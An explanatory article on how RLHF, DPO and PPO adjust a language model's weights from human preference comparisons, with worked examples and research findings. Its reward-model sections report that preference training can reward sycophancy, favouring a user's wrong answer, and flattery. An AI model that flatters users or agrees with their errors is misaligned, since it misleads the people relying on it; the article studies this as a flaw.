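# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation: how they change a language model's weights, and why some changes go unseen

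## What does it mean to train a language model on human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are methods for adjusting a language model after its main training so that it favours the answers people prefer. Both use comparisons in which someone reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. DPO appeared a year later as a simpler way to learn from the same kind of data. Both methods change the model's numerical weights, which developers influence through their choice of comparisons and training rule but do not set individually.

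### Tokens, weights and gradient steps

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Learning" can be a single token, but it more often splits into "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary (128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3) comes next. A sampling program draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. GPT-3, from which OpenAI made InstructGPT, has 175 billion weights.

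The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $T$ for the number of tokens in the response. The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If each token in a hundred-token response has probability 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. Practitioners therefore use the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.2 and its log-probability is −0.693 − 0.223 − 0.693 = −1.609. A log-probability closer to zero means the response is more likely.

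Training changes the weights in small steps. The gradient of a response's log-probability is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the direction and rate at which the log-probability would change if that weight moved alone. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the direction that helps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The step size $\eta$ is small, often around one hundred-thousandth. As a toy example, suppose a reply can open only with "Dear" or "Hey", and the model has one adjustable score for each word. Both scores start at zero, so each word has probability 0.5. The gradient for "Dear" is +0.5 on its own score and −0.5 on the score for "Hey". With a step size of 0.1, the scores become 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of "Dear" rises to about 0.525. The probability of "Hey" falls to 0.475, although nobody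 marked it as wrong. A real network has no separate adjustable score for each word. The same weights produce the probabilities of all tokens after all prompts, so a step that favours one response to one prompt also slightly changes what the model does on other prompts.

Developers first apply this procedure to ordinary text, in a stage called pretraining. Each step raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. Llama 3's pretraining covered more than 15 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues text more readily than it answers questions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models continue the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 fills in George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator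 from Arizona. Tülu 3, a further-trained version of that model, generates only a statement that Bush was president and the dates of his two terms.

### Why imitation was not enough

The simplest way to get from the first behaviour to the second is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same gradient step to examples of good responses. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and assembled roughly 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). SFT works, and nearly every training recipe still includes it.

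Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, noted three problems with training a model to maximise the likelihood of human text. The objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also raises the probability of every demonstration in the set, including the poor ones. Finally, a model trained only on human sentences has to continue its own when it generates, which can degrade the output. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that a useful model should know about a misconception held by half the population, for example, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

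Some behaviour is also hard to demonstrate. No person could easily operate the bodies of some simulated robots, for example, but people can still recognise a good backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do one from about 900 human comparisons, collected in under an hour.

Stiennon and colleagues ran the cleanest early test of whether training on comparisons works better than imitation alone, because both of their models had gone through SFT on the same summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with preference training to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of that advantage came from the preference-trained models writing longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter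 models, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. The better-known InstructGPT result, in which contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, is less informative because GPT-3 had been trained on neither demonstrations nor preferences, so the comparison mixes the effects of the two.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare results rather than score them because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Comparisons also trained the system much better than scores on the robot tasks, though neither was consistently better on Atari games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also found it hard to get consistent scores for text, and in synthetic tests they lost little by using comparisons instead.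 Comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, since judging an answer takes less skill than writing one.

Human preference judgements are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Their hired labellers matched them on only 38% of sentiment items and 46% of summaries. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, and the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from the task rather than careless labelling.

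### One preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Zeng and colleagues use the case of a student who owes a professor an assignment. A pair on that pattern might read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt, $x$ | My assignment is late and my professor has emailed to ask about it. What should I write back? |
| Preferred response, $y^+$ | Apologise briefly, give the real reason, and name a day when you will hand it in. For instance: "Dear Professor Lee, I am sorry that my essay is late. I was ill last week and will send it by Friday." |
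| Rejected response, $y^-$ | Say you had other things to do. Professors are used to it. |

The record contains nothing else, so it doesn't show why the preferred response was chosen or how much better it was. The obvious difference is courtesy, but the preferred response is also more than three times as long, contains a ready-made letter and opens that letter with "Dear". Training can reinforce any of these features, depending on the rest of the data, and this is one source of habits that nobody intended.

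### Two routes from the same pairs

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's actions are tokens, so "the policy" means the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. RLHF and DPO normally start the policy as a copy of the SFT model. A second copy, the reference model, stays frozen and is used during training to measure how far the policy has moved from it. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues create a substitute reference model by fine-tuning a model on only the preferred responses.

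| | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | SFT model | SFT model |
| First use of the pairs | Train a reward model to give each response a score | Train the policy directly |
| Next stage | Reinforcement learning: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and updates favour high scores | None |
| Responses that drive the policy's updates | Fresh ones from the policy itself (on-policy data) | The stored pairs, often from other models (off-policy data) |
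| Tie to the reference model | A KL penalty with weight β | The same β, inside the loss |
| Networks in play | Policy, reference model, reward model and usually a value network, which predicts rewards | Policy and reference model |

The table shows single passes. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teams in production keep revising the preference data and the reward models, so RLHF is closer to a continuing process. InstructGPT already allowed for this, since contractors could compare outputs of the newest policy and those comparisons could train the next reward model. But most of its comparisons came from the SFT models.

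Neither route uses much compute compared with pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for SFT and 60 for the reinforcement learning stage, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. These figures exclude the cost of human labels. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) puts the whole procedure at under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and infers that it mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Lambert (2026) similarly holds that the base model limits what this training can achieve, though he leaves open whether much larger reinforcement learning runs also teach new abilities. The small budget limits how much new knowledge the training can add, but the contractors' preference for a model a hundredth the size of GPT-3 suggests that behaviour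 can still change substantially.

### Origins

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings since at least 2008, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the idea to deep neural networks. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, judging less than 1% of what the agents did. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They changed the model's style with 5,000 comparisons. Training it to summarise with 60,000 comparisons produced what they called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues improved the labelling in 2020 and released about 65,000 comparisons. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach from single tasks to whatever customers typed. OpenAI made the resulting model, InstructGPT,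 the default on its paid service, the first time its alignment research had reached a product. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in May 2023 and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. According to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on the subject, other groups took until the autumn to find data and settings that worked well, after which DPO spread quickly among open models.

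### Where the two methods stand now

Two newer practices have changed the role of RLHF and DPO. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a final number or running a test suite, so no reward model is needed. In AI feedback, a language model chooses between responses instead of a human.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how post-training methods have changed. Lambert and Timbers both worked on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2. In 2024, Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training. In each round, a reward model filtered responses for SFT, and DPO followed, with no reinforcement learning on fresh responses. Tülu 3 used SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. In January 2025, DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage of R1's training. Several leading open-weight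 developers now train specialist models for areas such as mathematics or coding, then train a single student model to match the specialists' token probabilities on the student's own responses.

DPO became less common in this shift. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a June 2026 conversation with Lambert, Timbers says that most leading recipes since R1 have dropped DPO and moved preferences into the reward of the reinforcement learning stage. Lambert's explanation is that DPO helps most when a model is uneven after fine-tuning on text from many other models, and a cleaner recipe leaves fewer problems for it to fix. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. It remains common in smaller and more open projects. Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 all used a form of it in 2025, and *Limite 1B*, a technical report from November 2026,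 places a short DPO run before the reinforcement learning.

RLHF with a learned reward model is still used mainly where no program can check the answer. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super through a long series of reinforcement learning stages, ending with traditional RLHF. Timbers, who reports large gains from it, suspects that other developers dropped the method partly because of fashion rather than after careful tests. The open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) also finishes with RLHF, to make final responses concise, helpful and harmless. Its developers took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and filtered them to 75,815 because the full set noticeably damaged other abilities, including coding. They used an open reward model to score everything the policy wrote, and did not train on the dataset's own preference labels.

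Other training recipes don't use preferences. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) combines heavy supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with 200 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, describes this combination as the usual approach for checkable reasoning and for agents, arguing that preference tuning shapes taste well but correctness poorly.

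Developers who still train on preferences often no longer get them from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the DPO data of Olmo 3. In about 125,000 pairs, the preferred response is simply the one from the stronger of two models, such as a 32-billion-parameter model paired with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more are synthetic conversations of several turns. AI labels are cheap to produce in bulk, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the trained model may inherit the judge's biases. Companies with closed models publish too little to show how much human judgement remains in their preference data. Lambert guesses that some does, but that synthetic data plays a much bigger role.

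## How does a reward model turn comparisons into a score?

During the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the policy generates new responses that nobody has compared. Developers therefore begin by training a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. They train it so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one people choose.

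### From choices to scores

The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98.

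Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each response has a fixed value, that a rater perceives this value with some random error, and that the rater picks whichever response looks better at that moment. The formula holds exactly if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side). The model therefore treats all inconsistency between choices as noise around each response's true value.

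To train the network, developers minimise the negative log of the probability it gives to the choice that the rater actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the courteous letter to the professor a score of 1.2 and the dismissive reply 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted preference is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The table adds three variations.

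| Score of $y^+$ | Score of $y^-$ | Gap | Predicted preference for $y^+$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

A gradient step raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The step is scaled by one minus the probability the model gave to the preferred response. This factor is 0.31 in the first row and 0.69 in the third, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly move the weights most. On a single pair, moving the preferred score further above the rejected one always lowers the loss. When raters disagree, the average loss is lowest at a finite gap, which is 0.8 if 69% of them choose the letter.

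The last row has the same loss as the first, although both scores are 5 points higher. The data therefore determine only differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better. Developers have to set the zero point. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

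### The network and its data

InstructGPT's reward model began as an SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers usually read that number at the last token, after the network has processed the whole response. In the usual design, the score is a weighted sum of the internal state, so anything the model represents about a text, including its tone, layout and length, can contribute to the score. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved compute and training a larger one could be unstable.

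The comparisons covered 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs in total. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in several pairs. They got better results by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

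Labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without the screening test that the first had passed, agreed 77.3% of the time. To test the reward model, the researchers split the labellers into five groups, trained the model on the choices of four and had it predict those of the fifth. It was 69.6% accurate on the unseen group and 72.4% accurate on labellers from the training groups, so it predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have. A more accurate model may have been possible. If labellers judge independently, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that no predictor can be more than about 84% accurate, and the limit could be lower.

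The small drop on unseen labellers shows that the model had learned more than individual quirks, but these labellers came from the same contracting firms as those who supplied the training comparisons. OpenAI noted that the labellers' preferences are not guaranteed to match those of any wider population, and that the average labeller is sometimes the wrong target. It thought that when text mainly affects a minority group, that group's preferences should carry more weight. The instructions given to labellers also shaped the score. Labellers put helpfulness first when they ranked training responses, even for potentially harmful requests, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

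### What one number cannot hold

Disagreement between raters is common, and much of it is not noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets. In MultiPref, where four people judged each of 10,000 pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs, excluding those where the opposing preferences were only slight. In HelpSteer2, with three to five raters on each of 12,000 pairs, the figure was 24%. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the causes of disagreement. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, some people want six factors to consider when choosing a necklace and others want two sentences. Errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24% of cases, respectively.

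Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored pairs that divided raters about as decisively as pairs on which raters agreed, even though a Bradley–Terry model could represent disagreement by giving both responses nearly equal scores. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote did not fix this. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a strong public model at the time, gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 of being preferred when raters agreed, and 0.76 when most of them had called a tie. They found that a model that outputs a distribution of scores was better at distinguishing divided pairs from agreed ones.

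Some patterns of preference do not fit on a single scale. If three raters rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce those majorities, since A would have to score above itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward can represent the majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also shows that, under a standard model of random rankings with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that a single person's preferences can also form a cycle, when that person judges different comparisons by different qualities.

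It is less clear how much cycles matter in real data. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, looked for them in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two language models. Among 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in preferences, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is statistically significant but small. However, these votes compare whole models across many prompts, and cycles among individual responses could be more or less common. Developers who want to represent cycles can replace the score with a function of both responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one such design, which gives each response a vector instead of a number.

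### Which features raise the score

Length is the best-documented feature that reward models respond to. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets, so a network can use length as a stand-in for quality. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted simple linear models to two public datasets, using features that a program had found in the text. In HH-RLHF, educational content and clear, distinct sections were the strongest positive predictors of preference. In SHP, greater length and detail were positive predictors, and minimal detail was a negative one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") as sources of bias alongside length.

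Longer answers may be better, so a correlation between length and score does not prove a bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, therefore held correctness fixed. They tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to nearly three times that length. An older model strongly favoured the padded version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite fault of sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

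Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers. All five models preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the hedge came before the correct answer. By contrast, InstructGPT's developers suspected in 2022 that their model hedged too much because they had told labellers to reward humility. The direction of such a bias evidently depends on the data and the instructions to labellers.

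Reward models' bias towards agreeing with the user is harder to remove than their biases about length and hedging. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and found that public reward models scored agreement higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by deleting one direction from the network's internal state, but doing the same for agreement also reduced the reward for agreeing with a user who was right.

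The tendency to favour agreement with the user probably starts in the human data, though its size is uncertain. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 24 features to describe 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. Two of the features measured agreement with the user, and they were so strongly correlated that estimates of their separate effects may be unreliable.

### How reward models do on benchmarks

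A reward-model benchmark measures how often the model gives the highest score to the response known to be right. The original RewardBench is no longer much use. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the best models had passed 95% on it, and GPT-4 produced some of its answer key, giving an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* as a harder replacement, with 1,865 prompts. Except in the ties category, the model has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was first in their ranking, and was still first when Fein and colleagues tested it in 2026.

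| Domain | What the reward model has to do | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Pick the response that stays on topic | 98.4 |
| Safety | Pick the response that rightly complies or refuses | 96.7 |
| Factuality | Pick the response without false statements | 84.6 |
| Ties | Score all right answers above all wrong ones, without strong preferences among the right ones | 81.2 |
| Mathematics | Pick the correct solution | 77.6 |
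| Precise instructions | Pick the response that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Average | | 84.1 |

The scores are highest where a quick reading is enough and lowest where someone has to check the response step by step. A model with a high average can still have the biases above. The same Skywork model favoured the user's wrong answer on 31% of the questions it could otherwise get right.

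A reward model's benchmark accuracy only partly predicts how well it will work in training. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF results can get much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so the model with the highest benchmark score may not be the best choice. Benchmarks also use a fixed set of responses, so they cannot detect the over-optimisation that can occur once a policy trains against the reward model's score.

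### Are the raters the problem?

A poor score may be partly the fault of the raters rather than the method. If hurried contractors reward length and flattery, more careful ones should produce a better score. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) deliberately added gender bias to preference labels for a task in which a model recommends one of two occupations. They then used ordinary reward models to select the responses for fine-tuning. The more biased the labels, the more often the resulting language models followed gender stereotypes, which cleaner labels would have prevented. The effect carried over to film recommendations, which were not part of the training.

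But better raters would still supply only choices, and even a perfect fit to those choices doesn't reveal the reasons for them. The letter to the professor could have won for its courtesy or its length. Other pairs can separate these explanations, for instance if a short polite reply beats a long rude one. If two features go together throughout the data, however, fitting can't separate them. Corrections can misfire for the same reason. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers suppress length, the training pressure moves to features that correlate with length, most likely flattery and expressed confidence.

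Xing makes a related argument about flaws that are hard to see. In his model, the log-odds of choosing the better response depend on the real difference in quality, $\Delta$, on how much of it the rater notices, $a$, and on a default habit, $d$, such as favouring a familiar format:

$$\log \frac{P(y^+ \succ y^-)}{P(y^- \succ y^+)} = d + a\,\Delta$$

If raters have no default habit, a small difference that they see fully ($\Delta = 0.2$, $a = 1$) leads 55% of them to choose the better response. A large difference that they mostly miss ($\Delta = 2$, $a = 0.1$) also leads to 55%. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of this percentage more precise, but wouldn't show which case produced it.

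Uneven attention can reverse the ranking of two responses even when most raters choose the better response in every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but C's faults stand out next to B, so they choose B over C 88% of the time. If each pair comes up equally often, B wins more comparisons than A, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. Xing proposes helping raters notice more, which partly supports the case for better raters. The Chatbot Arena cycles fit this account but, as Xing says, do not establish that attention caused them.

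Early evidence suggests that asking raters for their reasons helps little. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether such information helps to predict people's choices between AI responses. Neither the priorities people stated nor the reasons they had given in other conversations improved the predictions, but concrete feedback on particular responses helped slightly.

Gaebler and colleagues instead wrote down the possible reasons in advance. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, had a language model score responses on the relevant ones, and fitted a weight to each. In the gender experiment, this reward passed on little of the added bias. The judgements behind it could still be unsound. When Google's Gemma 3 ranked responses under the constitution's guidance, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution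 discourages sycophancy. The researchers could see and change that weight, which is not possible with an ordinary reward model that outputs only a single score.

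## How does reinforcement learning turn the score into changed weights?

The reward model gives each finished response a single score, which does not show how to change the policy's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers directly raise the probability of the tokens they want, but in reinforcement learning the policy writes its own responses by drawing tokens at random. No derivative can pass back through that random draw, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators*. Developers therefore use policy gradient methods, which sample responses and make each one more or less likely according to its score. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with the best known of these methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

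### From a score to a gradient

Let $R(x, y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training aims to raise the policy's average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

The sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly. For a fixed reward, only the probabilities depend on the weights, and the gradient is $\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, so $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting this turns the gradient into an average over responses that the policy itself writes:

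$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Developers can estimate an average by sampling. The resulting update is the same gradient step as in supervised fine-tuning, except that the policy wrote the response and a single reward multiplies the gradient of every token in it.

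In the earlier toy example, a reply opens with "Dear" or "Hey", each with probability 0.5. Suppose "Dear" gets a reward of 1.2 and "Hey" gets 0.4. When the policy samples "Dear", the gradient on that word's adjustable score is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. When it samples "Hey", the gradient on the score for "Dear" is 0.4 × −0.5 = −0.2. The average is 0.2, which correctly raises the score for "Dear", but each sampled "Hey" wrongly lowers it, because any positive reward makes the sampled word more likely.

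Subtracting a baseline from the reward, here the expected reward of 0.8, removes this noise. The result, called the advantage, is +0.4 for "Dear" and −0.4 for "Hey", and either sample gives a gradient of 0.2. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the sampled response. This baseline also removes the effect of the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If every score rises by 5, so does the expected score, and the advantages stay the same.

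### One step of PPO

PPO normally keeps four networks in memory. For InstructGPT they were:

| Network | What it does | Do its weights change? | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes | 1.3, 6 or 175 billion |
| Reference model | Supplies the SFT model's token probabilities for the KL penalty | No | Same as the policy |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | No | 6 billion |
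| Value network | Predicts the reward from a partial response | Yes | 6 billion, starting as a copy of the reward model |

Each round of training began with 512 prompts. The policy wrote a response to each and the reward model scored it. The training program then subtracted the KL penalty:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If the policy has become twenty times as likely as the reference model to write the letter to the professor, the penalty is 0.02 × log 20 = 0.06, and a score of 1.2 becomes a reward of 1.14. The program subtracts each token's share of the penalty at that token but adds the reward model's score only at the last token.

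The value network then supplies the baseline. Before each token, it reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward still to come, $V_t$. If $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, the prediction error is $\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$, and the usual estimate of the token's advantage adds up this error and the later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

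The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, a token's advantage depends only on how the prediction changed when the token appeared. When λ is 1, the advantage is the reward obtained from that point on, minus the prediction. The example below treats each part of a letter as one token and leaves out the KL penalty.

| Part of the letter | Prediction before | Prediction after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
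|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear Professor Lee," | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| A rambling excuse | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| "I will send it by Friday." | 0.7 | 1.2 (final score) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

At λ = 0, training makes the rambling excuse less likely, but at λ = 1 it makes the excuse more likely because the letter's final score was still higher than the network predicted when the excuse began.

With the advantages in hand, the program updates the weights. InstructGPT's program split each batch into eight groups of 64 responses and made one update per group. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio, which divides a token's current probability by its probability when the policy wrote it:

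$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Large ratios can produce destructive updates, so PPO limits how much they count. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced this limit, the clip, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For each token, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

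where ε is the clip range, 0.2 for InstructGPT. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it, now has 0.13, and has an advantage of +1. The ratio is 1.3, but the objective counts it as 1.2. Raising the probability further would not change that value, so the token contributes no further gradient.

| Old probability | New probability | Advantage | Ratio | Value counted | Effect on the token |
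|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Still pushed up |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | No gradient |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | −1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | No gradient |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | Still pushed down |

The formula takes a minimum so that the clip does not apply when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. The gradient can then move the probability back, as the last row shows.

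The program also trains the value network to predict the rewards more accurately, and then the updated policy writes a new batch of responses. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses in 500 batches, with 4,000 weight updates in total. The responses were to about 31,000 different prompts, so each prompt was used about eight times.

The clip slows change within a batch, but it does not limit how far the model moves over many batches, because each new batch resets the old probability to the current model's value. A token whose probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten batches goes from 0.10 to 0.62. Only the KL penalty measures change from the starting model. Even within a batch, a token's probability can move past the clip range, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

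How much the clip matters depends on the task. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO with a clip range of 0.2 averaged 0.82, while training with neither a clip nor a penalty averaged −0.39. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues found that, for language models, the clip took effect less than 5% of the time and removing it slightly improved results. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so very large updates are rare.

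### InstructGPT's result

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tested the finished models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the far larger GPT-3. They also chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt.

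A better test of the reinforcement learning stage is the comparison with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. InstructGPT won 73.4% of those comparisons. (The released version also trained on some pretraining text during this stage, to protect other abilities.)

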